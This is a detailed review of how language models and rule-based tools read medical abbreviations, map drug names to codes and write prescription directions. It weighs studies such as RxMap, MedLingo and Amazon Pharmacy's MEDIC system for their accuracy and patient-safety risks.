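Ramachandran and colleagues name three prescribing errors that a good medication history helps to prevent: restarting a discontinued drug, omitting a current one and giving the wrong dose. Mistakes about whether a drug is current, stopped or changed can cause all three, and anticoagulants are probably the clearest example.

Suppose a doctor stopped a patient's warfarin after a serious bleed. If the software lists it as current, the next hospital may restart it and cause another bleed. If the doctor replaced warfarin with apixaban and the software lists both as current, the patient could receive two anticoagulants at once. A surgeon may also pause apixaban for a few days around an operation. If the list shows it as permanently stopped, the patient could be left without protection against a stroke. Staff who compare the admission and discharge lists may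 also mistake a wrong status for a deliberate change.

Other errors are less urgent but could still affect treatment. If the record shows that a patient started a statin they actually refused, a doctor may conclude from the patient's high cholesterol that the drug isn't working and prescribe a stronger one. An error about who stopped a drug does not change the medication list, but it matters when a doctor decides whether to suggest the drug again.

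CMED's scores, like those for the 2018 notes, are not weighted by harm, so a wrong initiator counts as much as a stop labelled as a start. The test notes contain only 67 stops across all drugs, so a separate score for stops would be imprecise, and one for stopped anticoagulants would be nearly useless. A hospital that wanted to know how often its software lists a stopped anticoagulant as current would need to collect such cases itself. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, it would need about 300 cases with no errors.

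## Reading and writing medical abbreviations

Clinicians write "D/C" for both "discharge" and "discontinue". Patients have stopped taking medicines too early because someone read "D/C" on a medication list as "discontinued" when the writer meant "discharge". The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) includes this case in its list of error-prone abbreviations, which it compiles from reports to a national error-reporting programme. Every entry on the list has contributed to a harmful or potentially harmful error.

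| Written | Intended meaning | What readers have taken it for |
|---|---|---|
| MS | morphine sulfate, an opioid | magnesium sulfate |
| AZT | zidovudine, an HIV drug | azithromycin, azathioprine or aztreonam |
| HCTZ | hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic | hydrocortisone, a steroid |
| NoAC | new oral anticoagulant | no anticoagulant |
| QD | every day | QID, four times a day |
| TIW | three times a week | three times a day |
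| 4U | 4 units | 40 |

Some of these mistakes come mainly from handwriting. ISMP puts QD in that group, because the tail of a handwritten q can look like an i. Software that reads typed text doesn't have this problem, though software that reads scans might. Typing doesn't prevent mistakes with MS or AZT, because the reader sees the right letters but picks the wrong drug.

Software that expands abbreviations can make a misreading harder to catch. A nurse who sees "MS 4 mg" can ask the prescriber what it means, as ISMP advises. If a model has already rewritten it as "magnesium sulfate 4 mg", the nurse sees a clearly spelled drug name and has less reason to ask.

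### The 2022 experiment with 41 acronyms

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could pick the right meaning from context, using 18,164 of the Minnesota snippets and 41 ambiguous acronyms. They gave it each snippet with a single instruction, such as "Expand the abbreviation: CTA", and no worked example. GPT-3 rewrote "LUNGS: CTA, intubated" as "LUNGS: Clear to auscultation, intubated", which means the lungs sounded clear through a stethoscope. In other notes, CTA means a scan of the blood vessels.

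GPT-3 was not given the list of possible meanings. A resolver compared its answer with that list and chose the meaning that shared the longest run of characters, so "right atria" counted as "right atrium". This is sensible for scoring, but the resolver always chose a meaning, even when GPT-3's answer resembled none of the options. In about 3% of snippets, the longest shared run was under five characters. A hospital would want to see those answers, because some of them may be made up.

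| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Clinical BioBERT | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| ELMo, pre-trained on MIMIC notes | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Latent Meaning Cells, pre-trained on MIMIC notes | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Always the commonest meaning | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| PubMedBERT trained on GPT-3's answers | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The best specialised model, Latent Meaning Cells, did worse than a rule that ignores the note. GPT-3 beat the specialised models, but they had been trained on many clinical notes and not on choosing between an acronym's meanings. To get an answer from them, the testers converted the acronym in its context, and each possible meaning, into lists of numbers, and took the meaning whose numbers were closest to the acronym's. Models trained for this task can do much better. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) cites a 2023 review that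 puts the accuracy of modern systems at up to 99%, although not necessarily on these snippets.

Always choosing the most common meaning scores so well because the snippets are spread very unevenly across meanings. In a filtered version of the collection, PT means physical therapy in 452 snippets, prothrombin time in 22, posterior tibial in 21 and prothrombin in one (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025, *Diagnosing our datasets*). A program that always answered "physical therapy" would be right 91% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.24, because its F1 would be 0.95 for physical therapy and zero for the other three meanings.

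GPT-3's macro F1 of 0.69 is far above the 0.28 achieved by always choosing the most common meaning, so GPT-3 was clearly using the context. The score is also 17 points below GPT-3's accuracy, which means it did much worse on rare meanings than on common ones. The gap probably exaggerates the problem a little, since a single missed snippet can reduce a meaning's F1 to zero. But a rare meaning can matter a great deal in a medication record. Prothrombin time, for example, is a clotting test that doctors use to adjust the dose of warfarin.

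Agrawal and colleagues then trained PubMedBERT on GPT-3's answers, after discarding those that looked least reliable. The small model reached 0.90 without any human labels. It seems to have learned from the same snippets on which the team scored it, so a test on MIMIC notes is more informative. Other researchers had created that test by replacing full phrases in the notes, such as "physical therapy", with acronyms, so the correct answers were known. Although the small model had no pre-training on MIMIC, its accuracy there was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for Latent Meaning Cells, and both had a macro F1 of 0.69.

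### Rare meanings in newer models

Some of the Minnesota snippets include the full form of the abbreviation being tested. Jia and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2022 experiment, cite a note that mentions an "enterocutaneous fistula" and then an "EC fistula". They also balanced the collection by keeping at most 50 snippets per meaning and dropping meanings that appeared only once or twice. On this version, Llama 3.3 70B reached an accuracy of 0.76 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.64. These scores are not comparable with GPT-3's 0.86, because rare meanings now counted for more and no resolver matched the answers to a list.

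Jia and colleagues wrote MedLingo, a set of 100 short questions about jargon from MIMIC-IV discharge notes, to avoid any clues that give away the answers. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96% right, and Llama 3.3 70B got 83%. The table compares some medically tuned models with the general models they came from.

| Medically tuned model | MedLingo accuracy | Accuracy of its base model |
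|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA 13B | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Meditron 70B | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

MeLLaMA, which was trained on clinical notes as well as biomedical papers, gained the most. Those notes included MIMIC-IV, the source of the test terms, so it had an advantage. But a hospital that trained a model on its own notes would have the same advantage. This is also one of the few tasks where medical training made a small model as good as a much larger general one.

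General models seem to misread some medical abbreviations because clinicians' shorthand is rare on the public internet. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV notes. Jia and colleagues estimate that it appears with that meaning in only 12 documents in Dolma, a public training collection of several terabytes. Of the general models they tested, only Claude interpreted it correctly.

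Drug shorthand shows the same pattern. All the models with public training data, which were mostly from 2023, correctly read MTX as methotrexate, "vanc" as vancomycin and "amio" as amiodarone. All of them failed on QPM, a dosing time that appears about 158,000 times in the MIMIC-IV notes and in an estimated eight Dolma documents. (The answer key for QPM is "every afternoon", although clinicians often use it for an evening dose, so that failure is debatable. The sample prompt also expands "creat" as creatine, when the substance in a kidney test is creatinine.)

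MTX usually means methotrexate, but the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) lists it as an error-prone abbreviation because readers have mistaken it for mitoxantrone, a cancer drug. A question with one intended answer tests whether a model knows the usual meaning, but not whether it would notice that a particular note leaves the drug unclear.

ASA is harder. It nearly always means aspirin, but in a few Minnesota snippets it means aminosalicylic acid, a name associated with drugs for tuberculosis and inflammatory bowel disease. The original 2023 LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters never identified this meaning, and the versions with 33 and 65 billion did so a third of the time. The number of snippets is probably tiny, but this kind of error would put aspirin on the medication list of a patient who doesn't take it.

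Aithal and colleagues tested models small enough to run on a single Apple computer, using sentences from biomedical abstracts instead of clinical notes. Apple's general model found 98.8% of the acronyms. Expanding them was much harder, and the best general model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.655. Two medically tuned models, MedGemma 1.5 4B and BioMistral 7B, did better, and the study reports about 0.81 for this approach. That score comes from a larger set of sentences in which the models were given the acronym to expand, so medical training doesn't explain all of the 15-point difference. Model size also matters, as *Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models* (2025) found GPT-4 well ahead of LLaMA on similar abstracts.

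The expansion scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so they are a poor guide to safety. An answer of "magnesium sulfate" when the correct answer was "morphine sulfate" would get half credit for the word "sulfate".

Aithal and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own confidence. Some gave ratings as high as 98% to completely wrong expansions, so a hospital could not rely on these ratings to decide which expansions a pharmacist should check. MedGemma's written reasoning was sometimes more useful. For a sentence about "ED staff" and "SP", it covered several possible meanings of SP and concluded that the context did not show which was right, which would be much better than a guess on a medication list.

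By late 2024, the best general model in these tests could read most common shorthand, but small models that run locally still struggled in 2026. No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on the confusable drug names in ISMP's list. The closest evidence is *RxScribe Bench*, where GPT-5.6 and other recent models still inferred some generic names incorrectly in September 2026, so ambiguous abbreviations may still be unsafe.

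### ChatGPT 3.5 on terse prescriptions

A prescription such as "ASA 81 mg 1 tab PO QD" consists almost entirely of abbreviations and numbers. In *Zero- and Few-shot Named Entity Recognition and Text Expansion in Medication Prescriptions*, Isaradech, Riedel and colleagues (2024) collected 100 medication statements from discharge summaries that mixed two languages and included local brand names. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 to label the items in each statement and write the statement out in full. Two experts judged whether each expanded version meant the same as the original. The team compared several prompts, some with a few worked examples and some with none.

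In the journal version of the study, Isaradech and colleagues (2025) report an average F1 of 0.94 for finding items with the best prompt, and 0.87 for expansion with a prompt that included examples. The expansion errors are more serious because the experts were judging meaning, but the score does not distinguish between kinds of error. A wrong drug name is far more dangerous than an unexpanded abbreviation, because a pharmacist can see that the abbreviation still needs explaining.

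Without examples, ChatGPT sometimes added details that were not in the prescription. Including a few examples in the prompt stopped this, which is an important result for such a small change. But the sample is small, and even if a model made no such errors in 100 statements, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

Isaradech and colleagues also ran the same prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and MedLM-1.5-Large, a medical model from Google. Most did better than ChatGPT 3.5 on both tasks. The team had tuned the prompts for ChatGPT 3.5, so the newer models might have done even better with prompts tuned for them.

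### GPT-4o's order sentences

A model reading medical shorthand has to work out what the writer meant, and a reviewer can check its answer against the original note. When it writes a hospital order or a pharmacy label, it has to use words that the nurse or patient won't misread. Even a model that correctly interprets OU as "both eyes" should write out the phrase, because readers have confused OU with AU, "each ear".

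In the summer of 2025, Henry, Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models management of medications*, tested GPT-4o on writing medication orders. They gave it five example orders and then the names of 38 other drugs, one at a time. For each drug, it had to write an abbreviated order with a dose, route and frequency, along with a version in plain words. Two pharmacists checked the results.

Only 25 of the 38 orders (65.8%) were free of both medication and abbreviation errors. Six had a medication error and eight had an abbreviation error, so one order must have had both. With so few orders, the true share of error-free orders could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 79%.

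GPT-4o repeatedly used forms that ISMP advises against, including OU and "SC" for an injection under the skin, which readers have mistaken for SL, "under the tongue". It also wrote "1 T" for one tablet and invented "QIDAC". Henry and colleagues interpret this as "four times daily with meals" and point out that people don't usually eat four meals a day. (AC normally means before meals, so even the explanation is open to argument.)

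The drug errors had little to do with shorthand:

- Hydralazine, for high blood pressure, twice a day, when patients need it at least three or four times.
- Bupropion, an antidepressant, as a 150 mg immediate-release tablet, which does not exist. The dose would have suited the sustained-release version.
- Diltiazem, a heart drug, twice a day in a form that patients take four times a day. Again, the schedule belonged to an extended-release version.
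- Diphenoxylate with atropine, for diarrhoea, as one tablet, when the stated dose needs two.

GPT-4o seems to have mixed up different versions of the same drug. This fits another result from the paper, in which GPT-4o correctly listed all available forms and strengths for only 138 of 290 drugs.

GPT-4o had no doctor's order to work from, so the 65.8% doesn't measure how often it would make errors when rewriting one. It had to supply a typical dose from memory, without any information about the patient. The prompt also specified a "simplified" instruction and didn't rule out ISMP's error-prone forms. Spelling out an existing prescription would be an easier task, and this experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do it.

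Unsafe abbreviations are also the easier part of the problem to fix. ISMP's list gives a replacement for each entry, so ordinary code could change OU to "both eyes" or QD to "daily" before anyone saw the order. A person or model would first have to work out what ambiguous entries such as MS and D/C mean. If a filter had corrected all eight abbreviation problems in this test, 32 of the 38 orders (84%) would have been free of errors. The other six would have reached the pharmacist in approved wording but with errors, such as a missing strength in an order for latanoprost eye drops.

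## Matching misspelled and truncated drug names to standard codes

Pharmacy systems and interaction checkers look drugs up by code, so they may not be able to use a name that a person can read. The US government's catalogue entry for *RxNorm* lists links to several vocabularies that such software uses, but the name as written must first be matched to an RxNorm code. *RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that does this matching for researchers by combining rules with a general-purpose model. The tool starts from drug names that have already been extracted.

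### What real drug names look like

Most of the test data, 22,624 different strings, came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. AHRQ, the US agency that runs the survey, interviews households five times over two years about their healthcare and its cost. Another 1,363 strings came from HIV research studies. These are some of Korpela and colleagues' examples, with the ingredients in their answer key.

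| As recorded | Ingredients in the key | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PEDIOTIC | hydrocortisone, neomycin, polymyxin B | one brand name, three drugs |
| POTASS. CL 10MEQ @@ | potassium chloride | abbreviation, strength and stray marks |
| DDAVP NASAL SPRAY*5ML | desmopressin | brand, form and bottle size run together |
| PPA/PYRIL/P-TLOX/PHENIR | phenylpropanolamine, pyrilamine, phenyltoloxamine, pheniramine | four shortened names |
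| GS-5885 (NS5A INHIBITOR) | ledipasvir | a development code instead of a name |
| LOESTRIN FE 1/20 | ethinyl estradiol with norethindrone; ferrous fumarate | hormones and iron under one brand |

Some drug names are misspelled, such as "BENZONATE" for the cough medicine benzonatate. Others are cut off, such as "SULFAMET", which could be either sulfamethoxazole or sulfamethizole, two different antibiotics.

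### How RxMap processes a string

1. The software removes anything in brackets, tidies the spaces and converts the text to capitals. It does not correct spelling.
2. A fuzzy matcher from RxNorm finds the entry that shares the most words with the string, then follows RxNorm's own links from that entry to its generic ingredients.
3. A general model, either GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the active ingredients. Its prompt includes the fuzzy match, with an instruction to ignore it if it conflicts with the original string.
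4. The software compares the two lists. If they are identical, it accepts the match and labels it high confidence.
5. If they differ, it converts every ingredient to its standard RxNorm name and compares again. "Acetylsalicylic acid, codeine" and "aspirin, codeine phosphate" both become "aspirin, codeine". A match at this stage gets a moderate label.
6. If the lists still differ, the software uses only the model's list. It looks for the largest group of ingredients that has an RxNorm code, removes that group, and repeats the search with whatever is left. These matches get a low label.

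Suppose the fuzzy matcher identifies only the two hormones in "LOESTRIN FE 1/20", ethinyl estradiol and norethindrone, while the model also lists the iron, ferrous fumarate. Standardising the names doesn't resolve the difference, so the software looks for a code that covers all three ingredients. If it finds none, it tries pairs, finds the code for the two hormones, and gives the iron a separate code. This matches the answer key, but the software labels the result low-confidence because only the model identified the iron.

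The model never writes a code itself, which seems wise. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write SNOMED CT codes for terms in discharge summaries. Working from memory, the models produced codes that did not exist in the current US edition 11% to 19% of the time. Even when the prompt marked the exact words to code, Opus 4.6 coded 45% of them correctly and GPT-5.2 coded 30%.

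Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system to help label the test notes. They acknowledge that this biases the accuracy scores in the system's favour. It affects the findings on invented codes much less, since anyone can look up whether a code exists. *From memorization to generalization* cites a likely explanation for such failures: models recall a code better when it often appears online beside its term.

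### RxMap's scores and its missing baselines

Korpela and colleagues compared RxMap with its own fuzzy matcher and with older rules from *Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada*, a project that standardised drug names in Canadian side-effect reports. The table gives F1 scores for exact codes and for individual ingredients, where a match for a combination product can be partly right.

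| System | Survey: codes | Survey: ingredients | HIV studies: codes | HIV studies: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian rules | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.720 | 0.877 |
| Fuzzy matching alone | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| RxMap with GPT-5 nano | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| RxMap with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

(The article's text gives 0.874 for fuzzy matching on the survey's ingredients, but the precision and recall in its table work out to 0.832.)

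With Gemini, the share of survey codes the system missed fell from about 15% to 4%. At 3.7 seconds and $0.0002 per string, processing all 22,624 strings one at a time would take about 23 hours and cost less than five dollars. Repeated strings are free because the software stores earlier answers.

Korpela and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model matters, although they call the two models' performance comparable and conclude that the choice matters little. On the survey's codes, Gemini scored six points higher than GPT-5 nano, a larger difference than GPT-5 nano made when added to fuzzy matching. On the HIV data, GPT-5 nano raised precision but found almost no additional codes (recall of 0.898, against 0.895 for matching alone).

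A bigger gap in the evidence is that both baselines were rule-based. Korpela and colleagues tested no specialised language model, and they tested neither general model without the fuzzy matcher. Their results show that adding a general model to rules helps a lot, but not whether a small biomedical model would have helped as much or whether Gemini needed the rules at all.

Cronin, Wiper and colleagues (2026), in *ArcMAP*, compared the two kinds of model directly on 6,179 medication names from five UK NHS hospitals. Each name had to be matched to an entry at the most general level of the NHS drug dictionary, roughly equivalent to RxNorm ingredients. BioLORD, a BERT-type model trained to place biomedical terms with similar meanings close together, chose the right entry for 92.9% of names without fine-tuning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the complete list of possible answers in its prompt, chose the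 right entry for 76.6%. Its five suggestions included the right entry for 90.4% of names, so many of its errors were in the ranking.

Counting common names more heavily cut BioLORD's lead from 16 points to nine. On laboratory tests, Claude scored higher, 43.8% against 37.0%, until Cronin and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on hospital data. Cronin and colleagues work for Arcturis Data, which makes the tool that uses BioLORD, and they tested only one generative model, which newer ones have since outperformed. The names were also tidier than those in the US survey ("methotrexate tablets", "humalog kwik pen"). Still, this is the closest thing to a fair comparison on drug names, and the specialised model scored clearly higher.

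A small model can also retrieve candidate codes for a general model to choose from. Kimura, Kawakami and colleagues, in *Mapping Drug Terms via Integration of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Algorithm*, used BioBERT to retrieve candidate RxNorm entries for Japanese drug names they had translated into English. A suitable entry was among the top five for 64% of drugs when BioBERT also made the final selection, 90% when GPT-3.5 made it, and 94% when Mixtral, an open general model, made it. Some of the entries counted as suitable matched only the ingredient, not the dose or form.

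### Agreement between rules and a model

RxMap's confidence labels are based on the idea that a fuzzy matcher and a language model make different mistakes, so they are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) illustrates this with 1,691 drug strings from hospital records, which it sorted into groups using both hand-written patterns and MedGemma 4B. The patterns almost never mislabelled a drug they recognised but missed every unlisted synonym. MedGemma could recognise unlisted names but might hallucinate. The patterns found 29 vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and MedGemma found 11. The team used the patterns to check every label MedGemma produced.

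In RxMap, however, the model's answer is not independent of the fuzzy match, because the model receives the match before it answers. When uncertain, the model may repeat the match, and the software would then label the result high confidence. Asking the model first and providing the match only after a disagreement would make agreement better evidence that the match is correct, but would require some extra calls.

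The confidence labels are still useful. Korpela and colleagues found that most errors came from the last step, which relies only on the model's list, so it makes sense for reviewers to start with the low-confidence matches. But the labels are categories, not probabilities, so "high" does not correspond to any particular error rate.

A specialised model's similarity scores can help identify wrong matches. When Cronin and colleagues used BioLORD to match laboratory test names to entries, the scores averaged 0.97 for correct matches and 0.81 for incorrect ones, where 1 means identical. The ranges overlap, so a cut-off would let some errors through and send some correct matches for review.

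### Details lost in the code

The remaining errors in RxMap often involve chemical detail. The software may return vitamin D when the key has cholecalciferol, a specific form of it, or replace a herbal supplement with the plant's active compound. For some branded products, it also picks the wrong salt, the chemical form in which a manufacturer supplies a drug, such as the hydrochloride or the sulfate.

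The salt often makes no practical difference, but it does for metoprolol, a heart drug. Patients usually take metoprolol tartrate twice a day and metoprolol succinate, in an extended-release tablet, once a day. RxMap is meant to identify the ingredient, and RxNorm generally drops the salt at that level. The key maps "MORPHINE HYDROCHLORIDE" to plain morphine, for instance. The code also omits strength and route, so "DDAVP NASAL SPRAY*5ML" would have the same code if the patient took tablets. That is fine for counting how many people use a drug, but a ward would need to keep the original string beside the code.

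### A doubtful entry in the answer key

One of the 20 examples that Korpela and colleagues print is "DIPHEN-ATROP", which their key maps to diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and atropine. The string almost certainly refers to diphenoxylate with atropine, a medicine for diarrhoea. According to the label for Pfizer's *LOMOTIL*, each tablet contains 2.5 mg of diphenoxylate and 0.025 mg of atropine, included to discourage deliberate overdose. The key also gives two separate codes instead of one combination code, which could have been a hint that the pair was not a real product.

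This would be a serious mistake in a patient's record. Diphenoxylate is chemically related to the opioid meperidine, and the product is a controlled drug in the US. Pfizer warns that it has caused coma, brain damage and death in children under six. If a child swallowed these tablets and the family's medication list said diphenhydramine, a doctor might not watch for an opioid overdose, in which breathing can fail up to 30 hours later.

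The entry also distorts the scores. A system that returned the single code for diphenoxylate with atropine would match neither code in the key and get no credit. At the ingredient level, it would get credit for atropine only. A system that guessed diphenhydramine from the first six letters would get full marks. Since a language model is probably more likely than a fuzzy matcher to identify the real product, errors like this could understate RxMap's performance. They could also overstate it if the similar names misled both the model and whoever made the key.

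Finding one error in 20 entries is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25% across the whole answer key. Even a small share of wrong entries would matter, because RxMap with Gemini appears to get only 3% or 4% of codes wrong. As with the n2c2 labels that Vedula and colleagues rechecked, someone would have to review the disagreements between the software and the key by hand to learn how many are software errors.

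### Small models that detect misspellings

Some systems check the spelling of a drug name before looking for its code. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, September 2026) describes two BERT-type models that detect whether a drug name is misspelled but do not correct it. BERTDrug processes text as word pieces, while CharBERTDrug builds up each word from its letters.

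Lu and colleagues took 69,824 correct names from RxNorm and created misspellings by adding, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, or by substituting a letter from a neighbouring key. They tested the models on names held back from training and on real entries from US nursing homes, where staff had typed "simethacone" for simethicone and "Zorfan" for Zofran. The baseline was a spell checker whose dictionary included the RxNorm training names.

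| Test | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxNorm, artificial misspellings | BERTDrug | 0.787 | 0.947 | 0.859 |
| | CharBERTDrug | 0.758 | 0.925 | 0.833 |
| | Spell checker | 0.689 | 0.941 | 0.796 |
| Nursing homes, names not used in training | BERTDrug | 0.631 | 0.712 | 0.669 |
| | CharBERTDrug | 0.630 | 0.778 | 0.696 |
| | Spell checker | 0.486 | 0.996 | 0.654 |

Both models did much worse on real entries. The spell checker caught nearly every misspelling there, but only because it flags any word missing from its dictionary, including 70% of the correct names. BERTDrug wrongly flagged 28% of the correct names. Brand names caused most of the errors. CharBERTDrug's F1 was 0.803 for generic names and 0.577 for brand names, probably because generic names share endings such as "-statin", while brand names like Xeljanz follow no pattern. Of the 100 nursing-home names that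 every model got wrong, 99 were spelled correctly.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than these scores suggest, because Lu and colleagues collected rare names to find enough misspellings. On the full nursing-home set, which includes names used in training, CharBERTDrug caught 78% of misspellings and wrongly flagged about 16% of correct names. If 1% of a hospital's entries were misspelled, then for every 1,000 entries it would catch about eight misspellings and raise nearly 160 false alarms, so nurses would soon stop reading the alerts.

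Lu and colleagues compared small specialised models with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On 2,000 RxNorm names with artificial misspellings, BERTDrug reached an F1 of 0.855 and GPT-4o 0.721. On 200 drug names from nursing homes, GPT-4o did better on most measures, although the small models still had higher precision and raised fewer false alarms. The specialised models seem to have learned the kinds of error their developers generated better than the kinds people make. However, 200 names is a small sample, and GPT-4o may have seen many of them online.

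A spelling check would not catch a correctly spelled name for the wrong drug, such as "hydralazine" (for blood pressure) entered for a patient who takes hydroxyzine (for itching or anxiety).

### Sending unclear names to a pharmacist and a physician

In *Harmonizing self-reported and free text medication data*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) used several layers of matching, without a language model, to standardise medication entries. The entries came from a long-running study of older drivers in St. Louis, who reported their own medicines. The team removed vitamins, supplements and over-the-counter drugs before matching, which left 16,902 entries.

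| Layer | Entries resolved |
|---|---|
| Exact match to a drug library | 14,273 |
| Fuzzy match, at least 90% similar | 5 |
| The team's own dictionary of name variants | 846 |
| Pharmacist and physician review | 1,778 |

The fuzzy layer resolved almost nothing, probably because its 90% similarity threshold was too high. It split names into short runs of letters, then divided the number of runs two names shared by the number of different runs across the two names. "Amitriptiline", one of the misspellings that Singh and colleagues mention, has a single wrong letter. If the runs are pairs of letters, it shares 10 of 14 with "amitriptyline", a similarity of 71%. A 90% threshold rejects it, along with most other one-letter errors in names of that length.

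Of the 1,778 entries sent to the experts, the software had set aside 376 as ambiguous because they had several possible matches or a borderline score. The pharmacist and the physician classified unmatched names separately, then met to settle their differences. They recorded each decision in the dictionary so that the same spelling should not need review twice.

Singh and colleagues report that 5.8% of entries needed expert review, but their table shows 1,778 of 16,902, or 10.5%. A later check of randomly chosen entries found no errors. The pipeline produces drug classes for research, ignores doses, and files a combination product under its main ingredient, so it would need changes before a hospital could use it for patients' medication lists.

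Language models may not greatly reduce the number of unclear names if the system's codes must almost always be correct. Hüser (2025), in *A machine learning approach for automating review of a RxNorm medication mapping*, describes a pipeline in which language models propose RxNorm ingredients and a second, trained model decides which to accept. On records from six healthcare organisations in the US and Brazil, 99.5% to 100% of the accepted codes were correct, but the pipeline found only 84% to 93% of the codes it should have. Hüser concludes that the accepted codes need very little human review. The missing 7% to 16% still need human review.

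## Writing prescription directions at Amazon Pharmacy

Pharmacies turn a prescriber's directions into the sentence on the label, which a patient may follow without speaking to a pharmacist. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) describes MEDIC ("medication direction copilot"), which Amazon Pharmacy tested for this job. Unusually, the researchers counted errors that pharmacists would have had to correct, as well as measuring how closely the software's wording matched approved directions.

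### How directions reach the label

A prescriber usually sends the directions as free text. A pharmacy technician types a standard version in plain English, and a pharmacist checks it. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back for correction, the error counts as a near miss because it was caught before reaching the patient.

Some errors are already in the prescriber's text. In *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*, Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018) examined 25,000 prescriptions that a US pharmacy chain received on one day in 2014. They found 832 ways of writing "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily". About 10% of the directions had a problem likely to cause confusion or delay at the pharmacy. Over half of the problems were missing doses, as in a prescription for atenolol tablets that read only "BID" (twice a day). One prescription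 for a tablet gave the dose as 5 mL, and another read "daily, M W Friday (not daily)".

Technicians also introduce errors. Pais and colleagues give the example of methotrexate, where typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" could kill the patient. Software that copies the prescriber's words accurately would prevent this, but if the prescriber left out the dose, the software would have to either stop or guess the missing dose.

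### How MEDIC builds a direction

Suppose a prescriber writes "1 tab PO QD pain" for a painkiller.

1. Hundreds of pharmacy rules clean up the text, which becomes "1 tablet by mouth once daily pain".
2. A small language model labels the dose (1 tablet), route (by mouth), frequency (once daily) and reason (pain).
3. Ordinary code looks up the drug in a catalogue and adds the missing verb, "take". It then puts the parts in a fixed order: "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain".

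The technician can accept, edit or ignore this suggestion. Five checks, which Pais and colleagues call guardrails, can stop it from appearing at all.

| MEDIC stops if | Example |
|---|---|
| A component conflicts with the catalogue | "Apply" for a tablet |
| A component has several values | "1 tab in the morning and 2 at bedtime" |
| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "1 tab PO QD", if the catalogue has no verb to add |
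| The frequency is missing | "1 tab PO" |
| A tablet or capsule has no dose | "PO QD" |

The atenolol prescription would presumably fail the last check, but a direction can pass all five checks and still be dangerous. If the prescriber wrote "daily" for methotrexate that should be taken weekly, the direction would be complete, and MEDIC would stop only if the catalogue listed the right frequency.

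MEDIC's language model is DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. Like the BERT models described earlier, it can't invent a dose. It has no clinical pre-training, so MEDIC's specialisation comes from its training task, rules and catalogue.

Pharmacy specialists labelled 1,000 real directions for training. The team then recombined their parts into 10,000 artificial ones, which raised F1 from about 0.70 to over 0.99. But the test directions came from the same generator, so the higher score is weak evidence of performance on real prescriptions.

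MEDIC can also compare what a technician types with the prescriber's text and flag differences. It flagged 95.1% of 795 past near misses. All of these cases contained errors, so the test doesn't show how often MEDIC would flag a correct direction. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that MEDIC performed differently in live use.

### The two benchmarks

The team compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole direction themselves. One was T5, a general text-to-text model that they fine-tuned on 1.5 million prescribers' directions, each paired with the version a pharmacist approved. The other was Anthropic's Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, which they prompted with up to ten example pairs.

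T5 needed 10,000 training pairs to outperform Claude, and with 100 it did worse than MEDIC's cleaning rules alone. MEDIC needed only 1,000 labelled directions, but it also relied on those rules and the catalogue. T5's extra examples did not necessarily cost more, since the pharmacy had produced them in its daily work.

MEDIC took 0.2 seconds per direction on average, T5 took one second and Claude took about eight, a difference that a technician waiting for a suggestion would notice.

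### Near misses in 1,200 prescriptions

Reviewers checked each system's suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions, looking for errors that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used the suggestions. Pharmacists then judged how severe the errors were. Amazon kept the counts confidential, so the table gives each system's error count as a multiple of MEDIC's, with 95% confidence intervals.

| System and error type | All 1,200 prescriptions | Only where MEDIC made a suggestion |
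|---|---|---|
| T5, near misses | 1.51 (1.03–2.31) | 0.58 (0.33–0.92) |
| Claude with ten examples, near misses | 4.38 (3.13–6.64) | – |
| Claude with ten examples, severe near misses | 5.87 (2.1–19.0) | 4.36 (1.44–14.0) |

MEDIC made no suggestion for about 20% of prescriptions (between 10% and 30%, since Amazon rounded the share to the nearest 20%). A missing suggestion can't contain an error, which helps MEDIC in the comparison on all 1,200 prescriptions. Where MEDIC did make a suggestion, T5 had 42% fewer near misses.

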